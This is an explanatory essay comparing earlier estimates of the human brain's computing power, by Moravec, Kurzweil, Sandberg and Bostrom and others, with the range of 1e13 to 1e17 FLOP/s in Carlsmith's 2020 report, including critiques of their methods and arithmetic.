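# Earlier estimates of the human brain's computing power compared with Carlsmith's 2020 report

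## What is being estimated, and Carlsmith's figures

Estimates of the brain's computing power are figures for how much computation a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Authors have offered them since the 1980s. Two of these authors, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, wanted to predict when computers would catch up with people. The estimates range from about 1e12 operations per second (a 1 followed by 12 zeros) to more than 1e21, which is a billion times as much.

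Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is a long report published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, as part of its work on when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found a range of 1e13 to 1e17 operations per second plausible. His range is a good basis for comparing the older estimates, mainly because he states the assumption behind each number he multiplies.

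### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain contains roughly 1e11 neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane, which signals from other neurons raise or lower. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon branches and ends at synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and slightly change the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers summarise the size of this effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience.

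An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Most published estimates multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate, which is the number of spikes a neuron sends per second, and then assign some amount of computation to each spike that arrives. According to Carlsmith, these simple estimates differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates, and differences in reasoning contribute very little. An error in the basic approach would therefore make all of them wrong.

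### Units that do not convert cleanly

Carlsmith uses FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Moravec used MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. An instruction may do arithmetic, but it may also just fetch a number or compare two numbers, so 100 million MIPS is 1e14 instructions per second but not exactly 1e14 FLOP/s. Kurzweil used calculations per second, which have no strict definition.

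TEPS, traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer can search a large random network of points and links, which depends much more on moving information than on arithmetic. A supercomputer typically performs hundreds of FLOP/s for every TEPS, so reading a TEPS figure as FLOP/s would throw the result off by a factor of several hundred. Confusing instructions with FLOPs probably matters little when the estimates span nine orders of magnitude.

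### Enough, minimum and equivalent

In his report, Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be *enough* for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform. He gives the example of someone who wants to know whether she has enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and counts the bricks in the only such bridge that exists. If it has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough. A better design might use far fewer, but the count doesn't show how many fewer.

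An estimate of computing power that is enough to match the brain could be far above the minimum needed. A V100 graphics chip has around 2e10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 1e14. Someone who counts synapses and spikes without knowing how the brain processes information could be making the same mistake. However, Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. For those tasks, the minimum would be close to what the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

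People most often speak of the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, but that number is undefined until they say what the comparison is for. They might want the least computation that could do the same tasks by any means, the least that could do them in a brain-like way, or the amount that the first successful human-built system will use. "Brain-like" is especially hard to define. A model could copy every ion channel (the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane), only the neurons, or only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, and each choice gives a different number. Carlsmith found no non-arbitrary place to draw the line, so he asks only how much computation would be enough.

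### Four methods

Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate a sufficient budget. The mechanistic method is to add up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. The functional method is to take a region whose job a machine can already approximate, as Moravec did with the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. The limit method is to derive an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. The communication method is to infer the brain's probable amount of computation from how quickly it moves information. Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which gives his range of 1e13 to 1e17.

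### The main calculation

The core of the mechanistic estimate is two multiplications:

- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second
- 1e13 to 1e15 arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The low end of the range uses the lowest value of every factor, and the high end uses the highest. The two ends differ by four orders of magnitude. One comes from uncertainty about the synapse count, one from uncertainty about the firing rate, and two from a modelling choice, the number of FLOPs per spike.

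The low value of 1 FLOP assumes that a spike simply raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount equal to the synaptic weight, which a computer can represent with one addition. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition, compared with the 32-bit numbers used in a standard FLOP.

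Real synapses release their chemicals only with some probability, and the effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over many milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs per spike to model that rise and fall. Carlsmith's high value of 100 covers this figure and adds what he presents as a margin for complications Sarpeshkar may have missed. Nobody has measured what the right number is.

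Carlsmith's less visible but more important assumption is that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives there. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time-step, often a thousand times per second. Even one FLOP per synapse per millisecond comes to between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP/s, so estimates made this way start at the top of his range. His assumption is reasonable if a synapse's weight stays fixed between spikes, since there is then nothing to compute. If important changes happen at synapses between spikes, as some theories of learning suggest, his method undercounts the computation required.

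### How often neurons fire

Many earlier authors assumed much higher firing rates than 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, often around 100. Neurons can fire that fast for short periods, but the estimate depends on their average rate, and the best evidence for that comes from the brain's energy supply.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, took an existing analysis of energy use in rat neurons and scaled it up to the larger neurons of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. After each spike, a neuron has to pump ions back across its membrane, which uses ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Lennie estimated that each spike uses 2.2e9 ATP molecules. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, gives the rest of the calculation. About 3.9e20 molecules are available for this pumping each minute, or 6.5e18 each second, and the cortex has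 1.9e10 neurons. Dividing the supply per second by the number of neurons and by the ATP used per spike gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron.

Lennie's figure for the energy each spike uses could be wrong, so he repeated the calculation with values that all tended to understate it. The average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. He also calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

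Direct recordings from living animals mostly give firing rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. Recordings probably overestimate firing rates, because an electrode picks up active cells more easily than quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* acknowledges the same bias in its own data, which come mostly from large cells that fire at a high rate. AI Impacts weighed the various kinds of evidence and settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

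Lennie's calculation covers only the cortex, which holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum and seem to have comparatively few synapses. Even if they fire more often, their share of arriving spikes may be smaller than their share of neurons. Still, the low rate looks like one of the better-supported parts of Carlsmith's estimate. Lennie would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude for the average to be 10 spikes per second. That average would raise the top of the range from 1e17 to 1e18.

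### Firing decisions

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires, given its inputs. This adds a non-negligible amount of computation in Carlsmith's scheme, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one, because he counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once per second or less, while a simulated neuron may need an update at every time-step. He therefore estimates the computation for firing decisions separately, using three models of increasing realism as reference points.

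| Model of the neuron | Updates per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from artificial neural networks | 100 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1e17 |

The simple unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive. Eugene Izhikevich's model reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons with two equations and requires 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the flow of different ions through the membrane and requires about 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond.

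Carlsmith regards the Izhikevich model as a decent default. His best guess is that Hodgkin-Huxley is more detailed than necessary, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to agree, though the field has no consensus. The version he bases his figures on treats the neuron as a single compartment and ignores its branching input fibres, the dendrites. He thinks the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate is probably whether dendrites do complicated computation of their own.

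### Learning and other signals

Many of the tasks in question require learning, so the estimate must also include the computation for it. Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike for learning, which gives from below 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The argument for a low figure is that many of the changes are slow or rare. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Learning algorithms are another guide to the figure. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, may take 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. More elaborate theories give each synapse many interacting variables, and 100 FLOPs would be enough for some of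 these theories.

None of this shows how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic estimate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might be adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so modeling this would take more computation.

Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other signals, which include slowly diffusing chemicals, direct electrical connections between cells, and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He accepts that some of them matter to what the brain can do, but each is slower, less precisely aimed or less clearly relevant than ordinary spiking, or no more common. Glia, for example, are about as numerous as neurons, so allowing each one as much computation as a neuron would at most double the total, and by one estimate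 a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

Synapses, firing decisions and learning thus all end up with nearly the same range. These results don't confirm one another, because Carlsmith did not analyse the three parts independently. He explains that he began with 1 FLOP per arriving spike and then noted what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

### Conclusions and caveats

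Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 1e15 FLOP/s could match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software, which he warns could be very difficult to write. He puts the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He finds the reasons to go below his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s stronger than the reasons to go above it. One reason to go lower is redundancy. About ten variables can often describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, so modelling every cell may be wasteful.

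In an appendix, Carlsmith gives more detailed probabilities for a narrower question. He estimates the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, where each unit and connection plays roughly the same role as its biological counterpart.

| FLOP/s required | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | about 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% |
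| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% |
| Above 1e21 | about 5% |

Carlsmith's median for such a model is around 1e15, but even for this model he leaves about a 40% chance that the answer falls outside his main range.

He also warns readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers. He is a philosopher by training, not a neuroscientist, and he describes the figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations. The experts he spoke to were not a representative sample, and he thinks how he chose them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. There are also few ways to check the estimates scientifically. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

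A computer needs more than FLOP/s, and Carlsmith makes the large assumptions that it has enough memory and can move information fast enough to keep its processors busy. A single V100 performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, well inside his range, but if each synapse takes one byte to store, holding all of them in memory would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s. The hardware needed to run a system is also not enough to create it. One image-recognition network of the 2010s took about 1e10 FLOPs to classify a picture and about 1e19, a billion times as many, to train.

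## Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates

Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision at Carnegie Mellon University, used the functional method to reach his best-known estimate, 1e14 instructions per second. He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and robot vision programs already did similar work. His estimate does not depend on synapse counts or firing rates. Ray Kurzweil also used the functional method, but he counted synapses too, and the figures in his books range from 1e14 to 1e19.

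### The retina calculation

The retina sends its results to the brain along the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image. It reports edges, where brightness changes from one point to the next, or motion, where brightness changes over time. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that the retina processes about ten images per second and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion. He then multiplied:

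- 1e6 fibres × 100 instructions per detection × 10 detections per second = 1e9 instructions per second for the retina
- 1e9 instructions per second × 1e5, the size of the brain relative to the retina = 1e14 instructions per second for the brain

People stop seeing separate pictures at roughly ten images per second, though they can notice flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 would raise the result only fivefold, so the choice of rate matters much less than the factor of 1e5.

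Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, assuming 1e11 neurons. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, but he meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His question was therefore close to Carlsmith's, and his answer falls in the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3e12 instructions per second, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he counted the result as support for his estimate.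 The check is very weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. A guess of 1/3 would have supported a brain estimate of about 1e13 instructions per second, and a guess of 1/3,000 would have supported about 1e16.

### Moravec's earlier figures

Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that 1e14 operations per second was his third estimate. In the early 1970s, he estimated the number of switching operations in the brain and compared it with switching in computer circuits, which gave about 1e12. AI researchers, whose machines then did 1e6, found this horribly pessimistic. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, he did the retina calculation, scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 1e13. For his next book, *Robot*, he kept the retina figure but scaled it by volume, which gave 1e14.

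Carlsmith dates the 1e14 estimate to 1988, the year *Mind Children* was published, but this date conflicts with Moravec's own account. Carlsmith may have confused 1988 with 1998, since a sentence he quotes from "Moravec (1988)", about the brain being 100,000 times as large as the retina, appears in the 1998 paper.

The 1e13 figure doesn't match the neuron counts in Moravec's 1998 paper. The paper gives the retina 1e8 neurons and the brain 1e11, a ratio of 1,000, which would produce 1e12. To get 1e13, he must have used a ratio of 10,000. He had remarked in the 1988 book that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so he may have raised the ratio to allow for this.

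### Volume or neurons

The journal that published the 1998 paper also ran *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a series of letters from Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others, with Moravec's replies. Sandberg, who later co-wrote a roadmap for copying whole brains, doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain, because it is highly optimised for one job and has to be a flat sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also objected to comparing the volumes of tissues with different structures and constraints. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and his figure of 1e11 to 1e12 neurons for the brain was 1,000 to 10,000 times the number in the retina.

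Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This looks like a slip, because a smaller ratio gives a smaller total. Sandberg's count gives 1e12 to 1e13, which implies that Moravec's figure was too large.

In reply, Moravec argued that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same energy and materials. He therefore expected evolution to get the most computation out of each unit of volume, however many neurons that took. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This example is a good reason not to estimate computing power by counting neurons, but it supports counting synapses at least as well as it supports measuring volume.

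Moravec accepted that the retina is not typical of the brain, and he did not know which way this would bias his estimate. The retina may have evolved unusually dense computation because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, in which case 1e14 is too high. Or the rest of the brain may have evolved better designs because its tissue need not be transparent, in which case 1e14 is too low.

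Sandberg offered a second estimate that did not use the retina. He assumed that the cortex has about 1e8 columns of neurons, that each column connects to 1% of the others, and that each of the resulting 1e14 links carries 100 spikes per second. At one instruction per spike, this came to 1e16 instructions per second. Moravec had relied on a count of this kind for his own estimate in the 1970s, but he thought he could learn little from such counts, because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation depending on how the parts are arranged.

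Carlsmith worked out what the retina figure of 1e9 becomes under each way of scaling.

| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

The range for mass is wide because estimates of the retina's weight differ. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. If Sarpeshkar is right, scaling by mass gives only 4e12. The range for synapses depends on a count of about 1e9 synapses in the retina, which Carlsmith took from Sarpeshkar but could not trace to its origin. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called his own scaling by weight a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better was available.

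Merkle used the same approach in *Brain limits*. He also allowed about 100 operations for a typical retinal computation, and Carlsmith reports Merkle's estimate for the whole brain as 1e12 to 1e14.

### How much the retina computes

The functional method has a clear advantage over counting synapses because it doesn't require knowing which parts of a neuron compute. Paul Hughes, another commenter on the 1998 paper, objected that Moravec had ignored microtubules, protein structures inside neurons that some people think perform computation. Moravec answered that his comparison began with what the whole retina accomplishes, so it already included the contribution of every mechanism inside it, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

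Moravec's estimate of 1e9 for the retina covers only the detection of edges and motion. According to Carlsmith, the retina can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, adapt to very different light levels and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Moravec's figure is therefore at best an estimate of the computation needed for part of what the retina does.

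Neural network models are one way to include the rest. Researchers show the same images to a retina and a network, and train the network to predict when the retina's ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, will spike. Carlsmith derives figures from two such models.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2e10 FLOPs to predict one cell's output for one second, but most of this goes into image processing that many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share it, the network needs about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e13 FLOP/s for a million cells.

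The model by Batty and colleagues (2017), trained on primate cells, captured around 80% of the explainable variation. Carlsmith estimates that it uses about 1e5 FLOPs for each 0.83-millisecond step, or 1e8 FLOP/s. He is unsure how to divide this computation between cells, so he assigns it all to one cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina.

These results are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled to the whole brain with the ratios in the table above, they come to 1e16 to 1e19 FLOP/s and 1e17 to 1e20 FLOP/s, mostly above Carlsmith's range. But he treats them as weak evidence that the brain needs that much computing power.

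One reason is that he doesn't know how the models would scale to a full retina. Experiments with the salamander model typically involve 5 to 15 cells. Dividing the model's computation among so few cells gives about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell, 200 times the number Carlsmith used.

More importantly, nobody has shown that the networks need to be as large as they are. Researchers choose a size that predicts well, and larger networks usually predict better. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images of 224 × 224 pixels each second, and presumably has to find edges along the way. The salamander model uses twice as much computation on a black-and-white patch of 50 × 50 pixels. Carlsmith would also be surprised if the functions that Moravec left out multiplied the computation needed by 10,000 or more. The computer scientist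 Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith he expected Moravec's numbers for robot vision to be accurate.

In addition, the networks have to predict individual spikes, and a machine built only for vision may not need that level of detail.

Still, the figures could be too low. Researchers have tested the models on a narrow set of images, and the retina has fewer connections, less feedback and probably less ability to learn than the cortex. Several retina experts were nonetheless fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. For now, the models provide stronger evidence that the 1e9 estimate is incomplete than that the true computing requirement is 1e13 or more.

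### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil published his main estimates in the books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *How to Create a Mind* (2012).

| Year | Method | Calculation | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Synapse count | 1e14 connections × 200 calculations per second | 2e16 |
| 2005 | Functional | Scaled up from a model of how the brain locates sounds | 1e14 |
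| 2005 | Functional | 1e4 per neuron in a cerebellum simulation × 1e11 neurons | 1e15 |
| 2005 | Synapse count | About 1e16 synaptic events per second × 1e3 calculations | 1e19, to copy a personality |
| 2012 | Functional | 3e8 pattern recognisers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles per second | about 1e14 |

Kurzweil's 1999 estimate has the same form as Carlsmith's main calculation, and its number of connections is at the low end of Carlsmith's range. But Kurzweil assumed that every connection constantly performs 200 calculations per second. With an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and one calculation per spike, the same 1e14 connections would need only 1e13 to 1e14 calculations per second. Kurzweil repeated his higher figure in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he expected $1,000 of computing to match it in about twenty years.

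By 2005 Kurzweil had two functional estimates. One came from Lloyd Watts and colleagues, who had built working models of the brain regions that locate sounds. The other came from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which took 1e8 calculations per second. Carlsmith classes both as functional, but the cerebellum estimate is also partly mechanistic, since it multiplies the calculations needed per neuron by the number of neurons. Its figure of 10,000 calculations per second per neuron equals Carlsmith's for the Izhikevich model. It is doubtful that this figure applies to other parts of the brain, because most neurons in the cerebellum have comparatively few synapses.

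Kurzweil's working figure in 2005 was 1e16, higher than either functional estimate. He explained in *About The Author*, a self-interview on the website for his 2012 book, that he had derived about 1e14 but used a range of 1e14 to 1e16 "to be conservative", so the often-quoted 1e16 is the top of his range.

Kurzweil meant the 1e19 figure as an upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's personality. He again assumed about 200 events per second at each of 1e14 connections, rounded the total to 1e16, and allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover complicated interactions in the dendrites. Carlsmith allows at most 100 FLOPs for transmitting a spike across a synapse. But even with Kurzweil's 1,000, Carlsmith's count of arriving spikes would give 1e16 to 1e18, so Kurzweil's high event rate again accounts for much of the gap between their estimates.

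The 2012 estimate depends on Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex, the part of the cortex he considers responsible for thinking. He describes it as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, some for simple shapes such as the crossbar of a capital A and others for abstract qualities such as irony. If the neocortex does not work this way, the multiplication has no clear meaning. The estimate's agreement with Moravec's 1e14 therefore adds little support for that figure.

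Kurzweil returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In a review of the book, *Will our children become cyborgs?*, polymath07 (2024) reports that Kurzweil now uses 1e14. But in a Science Friday interview about the book, he put the requirement at "about a trillion calculations per second", or 1e12, a hundredth of that figure.

Such differences affect his forecasts less than they seem to. polymath07 calculates from Kurzweil's chart of computing prices that the computation a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years. At that pace, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate changes when the hardware becomes affordable by only about ten years. Kurzweil told Science Friday that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, so 1e14 would cost about $740 and 1e16 about $74,000. These prices are approximate, partly because the newest chips on his chart are Google's,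 which customers can rent but not buy. Moravec had expected a $1,000 computer to reach 1e14 by about 2030.

Neither man thought that hardware would be enough by itself. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and software even more critical. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer is evidence for this view. In 2020 it could perform about 4e17 FLOP/s, far more than any of these estimates except the 1e19 for personality, but nobody knew how to make it do everything a person can.

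### AI systems as a check

Moravec had only edge detectors and a chess machine to compare with the brain. By 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler could use deep learning systems that recognised images, transcribed speech and translated text. He compared the computation these systems used with the brain's capacity for similar work. In his comparisons, a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s had 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity. He concluded that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity.

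This method depends on how much of the brain does the task and how well the machine does it by comparison, both of which are hard to estimate. In vision, for example, EfficientNet-B2 includes the right answer among its five best guesses about 95% of the time on a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, roughly as often as a person. But the visual cortex does far more than name objects. In mice, activity in the first visual area of the cortex also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. People can also recognise many more kinds of object than the test includes, and in one study image classifiers lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on a new set of photographs. Carlsmith treats comparisons with the visual cortex as only weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

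AI systems now do much more of what people do. Carlsmith's examples of tasks a brain can perform include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. By 2026, AI systems can do work of both kinds. If a system does a task using a certain number of FLOP/s, we know that number is enough for the task without knowing how the brain does it.

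The leading developers do not publish the size of their models, so the computing power these models use is uncertain. A language model that used 1e11 parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, to produce each word or part of a word would need about 2e11 FLOPs per piece of text, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. At 50 pieces per second, it would need about 1e13 FLOP/s. A model that used ten times as many parameters would need 1e14 FLOP/s, the same as Moravec's estimate. A thousand copies of the smaller model working together would need 1e16 FLOP/s.

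If real systems are anywhere near these sizes, 1e13 to 1e16 FLOP/s is enough for a great deal of skilled intellectual work. That makes the lower estimates of Moravec, Kurzweil and Drexler more believable than they were when AI could only label photographs. It does not establish them for the whole brain, which also controls a body, learns from a lifetime of experience and does many other things that a language model may do badly or not at all. Any of these could need more computation than mathematics does. But a system's failure at a task would not prove that the system needed more FLOP/s, because the same hardware might succeed with better software or training.

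## Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and the AI Impacts compilation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take to copy a particular brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's work. Their plan was to scan a brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a software model that, when run, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 1e15 to 1e43 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs.

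Copying a brain is a stricter standard than matching its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces both behaviour and its internal causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory if the person did. Carlsmith asks only about performing tasks, so a figure from the roadmap can be far above his range without contradicting it.

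To build an emulation, researchers need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes, but they don't need to know how those parts produce thought. Coarser models take less computing power, but their builders need to understand much more about how the brain works.

### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of emulation. They give no processing figure for the two coarsest, which deal in mental functions and whole brain regions, or for the finest, which tracks quantum interactions. For the other eight they multiply three numbers:

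- entities × FLOPs per entity at each time-step × time-steps per second = FLOP/s

An entity is anything the model has to keep up to date, such as a connection between neurons or the concentration of a chemical.

| Level | What the model tracks | Entities | FLOPs per entity | Time-steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of 1e8 groups | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
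| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 1e15 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 1e16 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 small molecules | 1e18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 1e19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of those proteins | 1e20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 |
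| Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | Every molecule's position and motion | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

Carlsmith noticed an error in the spiking row. Its inputs of 1e15 connections, 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time-steps multiply to 1e19, but the row lists 1e18.

The electrophysiology row has a similar problem. Its 1e16 entities are the variables of 1e15 compartments, with ten variables per compartment. A compartment is a short stretch of neuron that the model treats as uniform. Multiplying 1e16 by the other two columns gives 1e23. The printed 1e22 results from counting compartments instead of variables. Sandberg and Bostrom also say that each compartment needs 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, which would give 1e21. They call their inputs order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", but were not much concerned about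 precision because needing ten times more computing power would delay their forecasts by only about five years.

The figures for the finest levels are even less certain. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Henry Markram, in a 2018 video, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4e29 FLOP/s. The roadmap's figure for single molecules is more than ten trillion times higher.

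Most of the gap between the spiking row and Carlsmith's range comes from the 1,000 time-steps, since Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. At his highest firing rate, one spike per second, the same 1e15 connections at 10 FLOPs each would need 1e16 FLOP/s. The finer rows are higher because they include chemistry that Carlsmith thinks a machine probably doesn't need.

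### The workshop poll

Which row applies depends on scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for there being a level below which the details stop mattering. A programmer can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations, without following the electric currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a coarse model soon goes wrong. If the brain is like the fluid, emulation may be infeasible.

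Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 on how much detail emulation would require. The consensus appeared to be a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolome, or 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s on the printed figures. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some detail about protein complexes, although later ones could run mostly as spiking or electrophysiological models.

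This is weak evidence, because the roadmap names only 13 participants and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. The direction of the bias is hard to judge. Someone who thought every molecule mattered would have had little reason to attend a workshop on brain emulation, which would lower the estimates. But the participants were thinking about copying individuals, and some wanted more detail for that purpose than a generic brain would need.

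The poll nevertheless influenced later forecasts. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) generated 100,000 scenarios. In each, the level of detail required for emulation was drawn at random from a distribution centred near electrophysiology because of the workshop's consensus. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 50% chance of it arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance before 2040. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely his own guesses. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question.

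### The forecast for 2019

The roadmap also estimates when $1 million would buy enough processing power for each level. For the spiking network, it gives 2042 if prices follow the trend for ordinary computers and 2019 if they follow the faster trend for supercomputers.

The 2019 date conflicts with the roadmap's own price formula, which gives 2026 for 1e18 FLOP/s at $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom started from Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached about 1e15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, so a dollar bought 1e7 FLOP/s. They assumed that this figure would grow tenfold every 3.7 years, reaching about 1e10 by 2019. At that price, 1e18 FLOP/s costs $100 million. The supercomputer column therefore seems to give dates for a $100 million machine, although it is labeled $1 million.

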